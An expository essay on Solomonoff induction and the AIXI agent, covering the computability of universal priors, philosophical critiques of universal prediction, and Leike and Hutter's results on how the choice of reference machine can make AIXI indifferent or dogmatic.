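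Restoring the missing probability doesn't make the prior easier to compute. Solomonoff's normalisation does this by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every step so that they add up to 1, without changing their ratio. Another way is to discard all programs that print only finitely many bits, but Leike and Hutter show that for some reference machines the resulting prior can't even be approximated in the limit. On the machine they construct, the n-th of a special series of programs prints forever only if n belongs to a set that no limit-computable test can decide, and approximating the prior in the limit would provide such a test.

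| Prior | Probability of a whole string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| M, normalised | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| M without programs that stop printing | not limit-computable on some machines | not limit-computable on some machines |

C's predictions can be limit-computable too, if one chooses the list of measures carefully. With an oracle that answers halting questions, one can go through all programs that might define a measure and follow each for as long as its output is consistent with some measure. If a program fails, one completes what it has produced so far with coin flips. The resulting list contains all the computable measures and nothing else. Any function that one can calculate with a halting oracle is limit-computable, so C's predictions reach the same level of computability as M's. M has an advantage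 only for the probabilities of whole strings.

### Impossibility or compromise

Sterkenburg distinguishes between a reliable universal predictor and an optimal one. A reliable predictor would learn from every possible source. Restricting the sources to computable ones is an assumption about nature, and the statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, nature was under no such restriction. An optimal predictor would do about as well as any method people could use. This resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it may fail but will succeed if any method does. Restricting the methods to computable ones is easier to defend, because it concerns what people can do.

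An optimal predictor of this kind must itself be a possible method. If the possible methods are the computable ones, C does about as well as each of them but is not computable itself. M belongs to Levin's class, which seems to give it an advantage over C, but a method of prediction has to issue predictions, and M's predictions are only limit-computable.

If limit-computable predictors count as possible methods, Putnam's recipe works again. It uses a halting oracle to calculate M's predictions and produces a limit-computable sequence on which M never converges. A half-and-half mixture of M and this sequence is a limit-computable predictor whose total log loss never exceeds M's by more than one bit. On the new sequence, M's total loss exceeds the mixture's by an amount that grows without limit. Every limit-computable predictor can be improved on in this way, and so can every predictor at each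 higher level of the scale. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

A defender can reply that M is the best available compromise. It learns from every computable source, and a program can approximate its predictions in the limit, which meets Leike and Hutter's minimum requirement for an ideal model. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call M unsatisfactory on both counts. He also doubts that convergence in the limit makes a method usable. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, people can't carry out the procedure.

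Calling M the "best" compromise is also hard to justify. Normalised M, C, and W (Hutter and Muchnik's smaller mixture) all learn every computable measure and have limit-computable predictions. The half-and-half mixture above has both properties too, and it also learns a sequence that M never learns. M is the best compromise only if we restrict the choice to lower semicomputable semimeasures, and Sterkenburg finds that class an unnatural description of the possible prediction methods.

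### A universe with a halting oracle

Other critics think M's class is too small. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a post to an email list, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines aliens who sell black boxes that solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no fault. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior, which gives halting oracles zero probability, so the AI attributes the box's correct answers to chance and forbids the sale. Dai thinks people would eventually believe the aliens, so the prior fails to capture the ordinary notion of induction.

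Using more powerful machines to define the prior leaves the same problem, because the new prior gives no weight to machines that are more powerful still. Dai had earlier suggested measuring complexity by the length of descriptions in set theory, but the resulting prior would rule out a device that can decide every statement of set theory.

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a more general argument that, like Putnam's recipe, works against any candidate. Given any definable probability distribution P, one can pick out, for each n, the first object to which P gives a probability below a tiny threshold that shrinks very quickly as n grows. These objects have short descriptions, so a universal distribution should give them more probability than that. A second distribution that gives the n-th object a probability of about 3^(−n) exceeds P on these objects by a factor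 that grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied in the same thread that the universal prior need not assume a computable universe. Its purpose is to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including that of someone who believes in uncomputable physics. The regret bound implies that no human can beat M's total log loss by more than a constant, even in an uncomputable universe, provided that humans are computable.

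This reply works well for the aliens' box. Suppose the box states correctly, for each of the first million programs in some standard list, whether it halts. A short program can print all million answers if it contains the number of programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, then reports that the others never halt. M's total loss on the million answers is therefore at most about 20 bits plus a constant, whereas the hypothesis that the answers are coin flips loses a million bits. An agent that used M would soon reject chance as an explanation, even though it could never give positive weight to the hypothesis that the box will be right forever.

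The bound doesn't cover a person who predicts with the help of a halting oracle, because she is no longer a computable reasoner. A commenter on the forum post *does solomonoff always win* gives the example of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. A person with the oracle can calculate every binary digit of Ω, while M loses about one bit per digit, as if the digits were coin flips. The comparison is fairer if M's data include the oracle's answers to the relevant questions, since an ordinary program can calculate the digits from those answers.

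Even then, M might not learn to predict the digits. Leike and Hutter's proof relies on an earlier theorem about a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. Without normalisation, M's probability for the repeated bit falls short of 1 infinitely often, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. The regret bound allows this because it limits only the total loss. M's losses on the repeated bits grow without limit, but it offsets them by predicting the other bits better than a coin flip would.

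### Forced guesses and predictions in symbols

The bound also depends on how the predictions are scored. *does solomonoff always win* compares three games between a computable human and a predictor that uses M. If the players state probabilities and receive logarithmic scores, the human can gain at most a constant. If they bet part of their money at even odds, she can finish with at most a constant multiple of the predictor's winnings. In the third game, each player must guess 0 or 1, winning a dollar for a correct guess and losing a dollar for a wrong one. If Putnam's recipe generates the sequence from M's predictions, the predictor's guesses are always wrong. The human can guess 0 every time or 1 every time, and whenever one of these strategies has lost money overall, the other has made money.

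M still does well under the logarithmic score. Its mixture includes the fair coin, so its total loss after n steps is at most n bits plus a constant, and its probabilities approach 1/2. In the third game, however, tiny departures from 1/2 lead to wrong guesses that each cost a full dollar. Some commenters on the post thought this was unfair to M, and another replied that people sometimes have to act without knowing in real life too. A player allowed to toss a coin for each guess can break even on average.

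Dai accepted the bound for logarithmic scores, but added that people can write down predictions that no program can evaluate. His example uses the busy beaver function BB(n), the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can print on a blank tape before halting, which grows faster than any computable function. Suppose someone thinks the next symbol will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and is offered a one-dollar bet that pays BB(101) dollars if it is. She can see that the bet is worthwhile because BB(101) is larger than BB(100), though she can't calculate either number.

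The bound still applies to this example. BB(100) is a single fixed number, and the rules of a 100-state machine that prints it take fewer than 2,000 bits, so a computable predictor can have the number built in. The bound doesn't apply when a rule refers to BB(n) for every n. For example, a sequence could have a 1 at positions BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on, and 0s everywhere else. A person can describe this sequence in one sentence, but no program can generate it, and M's total loss grows without limit.

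This loss grows extremely slowly, though. Of the 20-state machines that eventually halt, the one that runs longest has rules that take fewer than 300 bits to write down. A program that contains those rules can find the first 20 values of BB by running every machine with up to 20 states for as long as this one runs. M's total loss on the bits before position BB(21) is therefore at most 300 bits plus a constant. Dai's point makes little practical difference under a logarithmic score. It matters more for bets whose payoffs grow as fast as BB, because a small difference in probability can then be worth any amount of money.

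Yudkowsky answered that good probabilities should generally lead to good decisions, except in environments designed to defeat the predictor. The forum post's objection is that calling such environments rare assumes a prior over all environments, including uncomputable ones, and Dai's argument from Berry's paradox suggests that no such prior exists.

Abram Demski, who also took part in the 2009 thread, pointed out that other uncomputable distributions dominate M, so Yudkowsky's defence doesn't single M out. The defence also doesn't require Levin's larger class, because a guarantee against every computable reasoner needs only dominance over the computable measures, which C has.

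## AIXI: an agent that plans with the universal prior

The guesses of a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior don't affect the next bit, so any other predictor would see the same data. An agent's actions, however, partly determine what it will see. Hutter's AIXI uses a universal prior over environments to predict the results of every possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

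### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data sent over a network. The robot's observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The history hₜ is the record of all actions and percepts before step t. A policy gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

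Over an endless life the total reward could be infinite, so each time step gets a discount weight γₜ, and these weights must have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ for some constant γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. With γₜ = 1/t², the agent becomes more patient with age, and at step 1,000 it looks about ten times as far ahead as at step 100.

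The value V(π, ν) of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected sum of discounted rewards, divided by the total discount weight. Rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. If there are also finitely many possible actions and percepts, every environment has a best policy.

### A mixture of environments

An environment ν gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the current action. Multiplying these probabilities over successive steps gives

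ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which have none. One can picture a program that reads random bits from one tape and the agent's actions from another. The forum post *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* points out that the actions are a free input to this program, so no hypothesis has to explain where they come from. AIXI therefore never treats its own choice of action as evidence about the world.

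Hutter calls an environment chronological if its percepts up to step t do not depend on actions after step t. As with Solomonoff's prior, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. AIXI's hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures.

This class includes every computable environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, often assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, or that no mistake is permanent. Environments in AIXI's class need not satisfy either assumption. Leike thinks the class probably includes our world, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories.

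The universal mixture over these environments has the same form as before:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Bayes' rule updates the weights after each percept.

### Choosing an action

AIXI chooses its action at step t by this formula:

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ ξ(eₜ | hₜaₜ) · [ γₜrₜ + max over aₜ₊₁ of Σ ξ(eₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁aₜ₊₁) · [ γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … ] ],

where the first sum runs over the possible percepts eₜ, the second over eₜ₊₁, and so on.

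For each action available now, AIXI considers every percept that might follow. It adds the percept's discounted reward to the most it could expect to earn afterwards, which it calculates in the same way from the longer history. It weights these totals by the probabilities that the mixture gives to the percepts, adds them up, and takes the action with the largest sum. The second maximisation is inside the first sum because the agent will have seen eₜ by the time it chooses aₜ₊₁.

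With only two actions and two percepts, looking 459 steps ahead means comparing about 10^276 histories. No program can compute their exact probabilities. If several actions tie for best, AIXI may take any of them.

The goal doesn't have to be a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the discounted sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history. Continuity means, roughly, that the distant future makes little difference to utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose rewards aren't discounted, and the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at step t. The agent should take action 1 at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a larger reward.

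### Two environments on two machines

Suppose only two environments are possible. Environment A gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and environment B does the reverse. On one reference machine, A has a 10-bit program and B a 13-bit program, so their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1. On another machine, A's program is 15 bits long and B's is still 13.

| Program lengths (A, B) | Weights (A : B) | Expected reward for "left" | Expected reward for "right" | First action |
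|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 13 | 8 : 1 | 8/9 | 1/9 | left |
| 15, 13 | 1 : 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | right |

The agent learns from the first reward which environment it is in, and from then on it acts correctly on either machine. With γ = 0.99, a wrong first guess reduces the total value by 1 per cent. But if the first action fixed all later rewards, an agent in A that started with "right" would never get any reward. An agent's actions before it has any evidence depend entirely on the prior, and it may not be able to undo their effects.

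By contrast, the class of hypotheses determines which environments the agent can learn about, as it does in prediction. Both machines give A and B positive weight, so the agent can learn the same things from the first reward with either one.

The weights can also matter long after the start, because an agent gets no direct evidence about actions it never tries. Suppose a lever always gives a reward of 1/2, while a button always gives 0 in environment C and 1 in environment D. Pulling the lever has the same result in both environments, so it never changes their relative weights. Pressing the button once would show the agent which environment it is in. Under geometric discounting, an agent following the formula presses the button only if the odds against D are below 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 to 1 when γ = 0.99.

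If D's program is six bits longer than C's, the odds are 64 to 1 against D. AIXI presses the button at once, and earns 1 at every step if D is real. If D's program is seven bits longer, the odds are 128 to 1, and AIXI pulls the lever forever. A one-bit difference in program length can therefore halve what the agent earns over its whole life, and program length depends on the reference machine.

### Missing probability: death or ignorance

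The prior also affects how likely the agent thinks it is that its percepts will stop. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one. An agent that maximises expected reward has to assign some value to the missing probability.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death in this sense is equivalent to moving into a state where every reward is 0. Whether death is attractive therefore depends on where 0 falls in the range of rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death at least as good as any other outcome, and they show that an agent that knows its environment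 will then seek death. If no probability were missing, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the best policy.

Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance instead. A stalled program gives no further predictions, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, one for each way of distributing it. To get a single value from this set, they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst continuation.

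One of their examples, the "perilous" environment, illustrates the difference. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first row of the table below, and the other rows follow from their definitions.

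| Interpretation and rewards | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, rewards −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

If missing probability means death, subtracting 3 from both rewards reverses the agent's choice. If it means ignorance, action 2 is better both before and after the subtraction, because even the worst continuation gives the lower of the two rewards at every step.

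In standard AIXI the two interpretations give the same values. The lowest possible reward is 0, so the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, as in the death state. This helps explain why Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device and say that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". The interpretation does matter when the rewards have a different range.

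Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with real danger. They also admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of normalising the probabilities might be better than either interpretation.

### Learning the value of its own policy

AIXI does come to predict its own rewards correctly. Let μ be the true environment and π any policy. If μ has positive weight in the mixture, then with probability 1

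V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

as the history grows, where both values refer to future rewards given the history so far. This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the difference vanishes on average, and Leike's thesis contains the stronger one.

The proof combines dominance with a classical theorem on Bayesian learning. Together they imply that if the agent follows π, the mixture's predictions about the whole future converge to those of μ. The value is an expectation of a bounded sum of rewards, so it converges as well.

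The result assumes that μ belongs to the class, a condition known as a grain of truth. It holds for any positive weights, not only those based on complexity. Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that always plans with a single environment instead of a mixture, choosing the one that gives the shortest combined description of the environment and the percepts so far.

However, convergence doesn't imply good behaviour. The agent that pulls the lever forever expects a value of 1/2 and gets it in both C and D. Its predictions are perfect from the first step, even though it could have earned twice as much in D. On-policy convergence concerns only the policy the agent follows, and better policies may exist that it has no reason to try.

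### Optimality across environments

No policy can be best in every environment, because A and B reward opposite first actions. Hutter therefore looked for other senses in which AIXI might be optimal.

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. If A and B are the only environments, always going left is not Pareto optimal, because a policy that starts with "left" and switches after a reward of 0 does equally well in A and better in B. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If some other policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average value would be higher than AIXI's, since every weight is positive. This is impossible because AIXI maximises that average. As with convergence, the proof works for any positive weights. Pareto optimality is a very weak guarantee,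 however, since Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class.

A stronger-sounding result uses a numerical score. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy is its average value with complexity weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

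The class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, so no policy scores exactly 0 or exactly 1. AIXI has the highest possible score. An extremely low score takes as much skill as an extremely high one, because the lowest belongs to an agent that plans in the same way as AIXI but minimises reward.

AIXI isn't computable, but computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score. With γ = 0.99, a policy can get within 0.01 by following a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history in the first 459 steps. The table would be astronomically large, but it is finite, so some program contains it.

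Self-optimisation is the only one of Hutter's results that guarantees the best possible value in the true environment. It applies to classes of environments for which a single policy can approach the best value in every member. Roughly, if such a policy could still approach the best value after the actions a Bayesian agent has already taken, the Bayesian agent's value also converges to the best possible.

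This isn't possible for the class of all computable environments. The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent's horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. The process is ergodic if the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in finite time, whatever policy it follows. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake.

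The lever and the button form a very simple process of this kind. With γ = 0.99, a useless press always loses 1 per cent of the remaining value, so an agent with odds of 128 to 1 against D never presses the button. With discount weights of 1/t², the share lost to a useless press shrinks over time, and the same agent presses the button after about 250 steps. Any positive weight on D would eventually lead it to do so, and the complexity weights affect only how long this takes.

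### How far AIXI is optimal by definition

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue for treating AIXI as central to the theory of agents. The group works mainly at Google DeepMind and includes Hutter, Legg and Wyeth. They ask what AI systems might become once they surpass human abilities. They argue that extrapolating from existing systems could mislead, because superintelligent systems may be very different. AIXI lets them start instead from a limit that real systems can approach but never reach.

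They argue for this role first because the class of hypotheses covers every computable task, including those that involve other computable agents. They regard the complexity weights as "not an arbitrary choice", because they follow from first principles in algorithmic information theory. The formula also needs no extra rule for exploration. An action likely to reveal something useful raises the rewards the agent expects later, and the agent stops exploring once it is certain enough. Finally, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

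This last claim is true almost entirely by definition. Hutter defined AIXI as the policy that maximises V(π, ξ), and the Legg–Hutter score is V(π, ξ). Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI is the upper bound of this measure "by definition". One still has to prove that a maximising policy exists, which requires bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and percepts, and a finite sum of discount weights. But the same argument would make any Bayesian agent the most intelligent one when intelligence is measured with its own prior. In the toy example, "left" scores 8/9 on one machine and 1/5 on the other, and AIXI takes whichever action scores highest on its own machine.

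Genewein and colleagues also compare AIXI with specialised systems. They accept that a large neural network may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but claim that AIXI must eventually win as the set becomes broader. The guarantee holds if the growing set approaches the Legg–Hutter average, including its weights. A broad set of tasks weighted very differently from that average could still favour another agent.

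Whether AIXI deserves its central place therefore depends on whether this average is the right measure of intelligence. Complexity weights were used in prediction because they give the best regret bounds, up to a constant, and those bounds hold on every sequence. That reason is weaker for agents. Dominance ensures that AIXI's average value is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the best value in μ, but the average is over all environments, so this bound doesn't prevent AIXI from earning almost nothing in μ itself. In the example of the lever and the button, one bit of difference between two machines permanently changed the agent's behaviour.

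Genewein and colleagues concede some of this. They write that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in ours, and that the choice of machine may matter in practice as well as in theory. Restricting the class to tasks of human interest would bring the measure closer to what people care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. They suggest instead training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from the sources that matter.

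*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* defends AIXI without relying on its optimality. Many criticisms of AIXI, according to the post, are "roughly correct but insufficiently formal". Even critics usually accept that AIXI is an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting, so working out where it fails should teach researchers about the problems that any powerful agent would face. This is a good reason for theorists to study AIXI, but it doesn't show that the universal prior is the right one for an agent. Leike and Hutter had already proved in 2015 that AIXI's Legg–Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if AIXI plans with one universal prior and the score is calculated with another.

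## Universal priors that make AIXI fail

Changing the reference machine changes M's regret bound by a constant number of bits, however long the data are, but AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) construct universal priors that make AIXI treat all its actions as equally good, or follow almost any policy the designer chooses. Each of these priors gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so each is as universal as any other.

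### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about the first m steps of its life. Starting from an ordinary reference machine U, Leike and Hutter build a machine U′ that reads m extra bits, s₁…sₘ, before it reads a program p. At each step t, U′ swaps the agent's action for the other one if sₜ is 1 and leaves it alone if sₜ is 0. The program receives the result:

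U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, a₁…aₜ xor s₁…sₜ).

U′ is still universal, because a program with m zeros in front of it runs exactly as it does on U.

The prior comes from feeding the machine random bits, so all 2^m settings of the extra bits are equally probable. At each step, the extra bit acts like a coin flip that decides whether the two actions swap effects, so the program receives a 0 or a 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever the agent does. The probabilities of the first m percepts therefore don't depend on the agent's actions. Every policy has the same expected value, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

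Experience doesn't help the agent choose between actions. Suppose m is 1,000 and, for the first 500 steps, "left" has always brought a reward of 1 and "right" a reward of 0. The extra bit for step 501 is independent of everything before it, so the agent still expects the same reward from both actions.

This construction must be tailored to the agent's lifetime. A machine built for 1,000 steps stops swapping actions after step 1,000, so an agent that lives longer is no longer indifferent. All programs on U′ are also longer than m bits, so even a predictor's error bound would guarantee nothing about its first m predictions. A predictor overcomes this limit by waiting for more data, but waiting doesn't help with Leike and Hutter's other construction.

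### The dogmatic prior

Choose any computable policy π, such as "always go left" or "do nothing". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that copies the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. From the agent's first deviation onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. This environment belongs to AIXI's class, because ξ is itself a member of the class and a program can check each action against π. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

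ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every environment keeps a fixed fraction of its old weight, so ξ′ is again a universal mixture. With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1. AIXI then reasons as follows:

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule leaves their ratio at 100 to 1, so the threat keeps a posterior weight of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, forever.
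2. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ. The deviation is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.
3. If the agent carries on with π, both parts of the mixture give the same expectation, which is π's value under ξ. As long as this is above 0.01, following π is the only optimal action.

If AIXI deviated from π once and received any reward, that would refute the threat, because ν assigns that outcome zero probability. But AIXI never deviates, and following π produces no evidence against ν. The agent has a reason to deviate only if it comes to expect almost no reward from π.

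In the earlier example of the lever and the button, an agent that grew more patient with age eventually pressed the button, because a useless press wasted a shrinking share of its future. Patience does not have this effect here. If π is "always pull the lever" and the lever gives a reward of 1/2, pressing the button puts the agent's whole future at risk, so pressing it is worth at most 0.0099 under any discounting.

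*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a run with a prior of this kind. A Bayesian agent starts in the corner of a grid and believes that the neighbouring squares are very probably traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, and it loses 1 point per step while it waits. The grid contains no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole simulation and never collects a positive reward.

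The problem doesn't depend on ξ belonging to its own class. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adapts the proof to mixtures that lie outside the class they mix. He pairs every environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends any agent that deviates to hell, then moves 99 per cent of each environment's weight to its copy. So restricting the class to the computable measures, as the mixture C did for prediction, would leave the agent just as vulnerable.

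### A correct prediction and a wrong guess

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to sequence prediction. The agent guesses the next bit, gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and then sees the bit. A policy that guesses only every third bit correctly earns an average reward of 1/3. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half.

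Suppose the sequence consists entirely of 1s and the policy guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The agent's mixture soon assigns a probability near 1 to the next bit being a 1. When the policy requires a guess of 0, the agent expects to be wrong and earn nothing on that step. It guesses 0 anyway because it expects to earn about 1/3 in the long run by following the policy, and it thinks guessing 1 would almost certainly lead to hell.

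The same method works in simpler settings. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent playing any machine that pays something on average. In a Markov decision process, it can keep the agent in any loop with a positive expected reward.

### Why dominance protects predictions but not actions

The dogmatic prior still has the dominance property. For any actions and percepts, ξ′ gives the percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss on them exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. On-policy convergence also holds, and the agent correctly predicts the rewards of the policy it follows.

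In pure prediction, a false hypothesis can start with more weight than the true one and quickly end up with less, as the fair coin did on a run of 1s in the first example. Both hypotheses assign probabilities to the same bits, so any difference that matters for the forecasts eventually shows up in the data.

The hypotheses ν and ξ differ only about the results of actions that the agent doesn't take. Dominance compares the probabilities that two mixtures give to the same percepts after the same actions, but an agent has to compare different actions, and its choice determines which data it will get. A constant factor in the weights can therefore determine the first action, and through it everything the agent observes. This is why Leike writes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Changing the universal Turing machine can make an agent lose nearly all the reward available to it.

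Genewein and colleagues consider it a strength that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, but a dogmatic prior makes it that certain from the start.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the scorer's machine

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π as closely as one likes. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, for example, steps after the first 459 contribute less than 1 per cent of the total value. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive expected value after each, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies π for all 459 steps, and its value differs from π's by less than 0.01 in every environment, even an uncomputable one. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the imitation can be exact and π needn't be computable.

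Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the Legg–Hutter score.

AIXI can score close to the minimum possible under ξ, because some computable policy comes arbitrarily close to that minimum and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate it.

The same can happen if AIXI stays the same and the scoring changes. Let a₁ be AIXI's first action. Suppose that 99 per cent of the weight in the score goes to an environment where a₁ leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

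Finally, any computable policy can score close to the maximum for intelligence under some universal prior. For example, the dogmatic prior for the policy "do nothing" makes AIXI follow that policy almost exactly. AIXI has the highest score under its own prior, so doing nothing scores almost as high as the most intelligent behaviour possible, even though the score still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

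These results are consistent with the claim by Genewein and colleagues that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but that claim holds even for the prior under which AIXI does nothing. Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concludes in his thesis that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior.

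### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality avoids this dependence because its definition doesn't mention weights. Unfortunately, every policy is Pareto optimal in a class as large as AIXI's.

In the earlier example, "always go left" was not Pareto optimal, because a policy that switched to "right" after a reward of 0 did equally well in environment A and better in B. We can add a third environment, C, that gives a reward of 0 for the first action, then 1 forever if the second action is "left" and 0 forever if it is "right". The switching policy gets no reward in C, so it no longer does at least as well as "always go left" in every environment.

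Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy" environment, and their proof shows that every policy has one against every rival:

1. Suppose a rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in some environment.
2. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h that both of them can produce.
3. Define an environment that replays the percepts of h and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise.
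4. Both policies earn the same rewards during h. Afterwards π earns 1 at every step and the rival earns 0, so the rival does worse here, which contradicts the assumption.

The buddy environment contains only one finite history and one action, so a program can generate it even if π is uncomputable. Because it also has finitely many internal states, the result applies to much smaller classes of environments than AIXI's. Leike's thesis extends the proof to stochastic policies. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, but an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

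### Agents that threats can't hold

An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at sequence prediction with any universal prior. In the earlier example, the sequence is all 1s and the policy guesses 1, 0, 0. When the policy requires a 0, the short-sighted agent expects that guess to be wrong, while it expects a reward of about 0.0099 for deviating. It deviates once its mixture gives the next 1 a probability above about 99 per cent, and the reward of 1 that it receives permanently refutes the threat. An agent that looks further ahead would have kept obeying to protect its later rewards.

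The other exception is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes and whose horizon grows without limit. No ergodic process contains a permanent hell, but the horizon must also grow because a long punishment can work as well as a permanent one. With γ = 0.99, a 1,000-step punishment takes up all but about 0.004 per cent of the remaining value. With discount weights of 1/t², an agent at step 100,000 loses only about 1 per cent of its remaining value to the same punishment.

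The agent's prior must be restricted to this smaller class. Placing AIXI in an ergodic environment isn't enough, because its own class still contains hells, and the possibility of being in one may deter it from exploring. Restricting the class rules out these hells, which reweighting the full class can't do, and any positive weights on the smaller class are then sufficient.

### Are these machines contrived?

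Nobody would choose a reference machine with a threat built into it, and Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. One could try to exclude such machines by requiring short translators between them and some ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths, in bits:

| Prior | To run the bad machine on U | To run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
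| Dogmatic prior for the policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

A limit on the right-hand column would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a life of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 bits. It would do much less against the dogmatic prior, whose translator needs 7 bits when ε = 0.01 and only 20 when ε is one in a million. The middle column does not help much either if π is a policy like "always go left", which has a very short program. Interpreters between ordinary programming languages are far longer than 20 bits, so a rule loose enough to allow a choice among those languages could easily allow a dogmatic machine too.

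The rule also requires choosing U first, as Leike and Hutter note, and attempts to single out a natural machine have not settled which U to choose.

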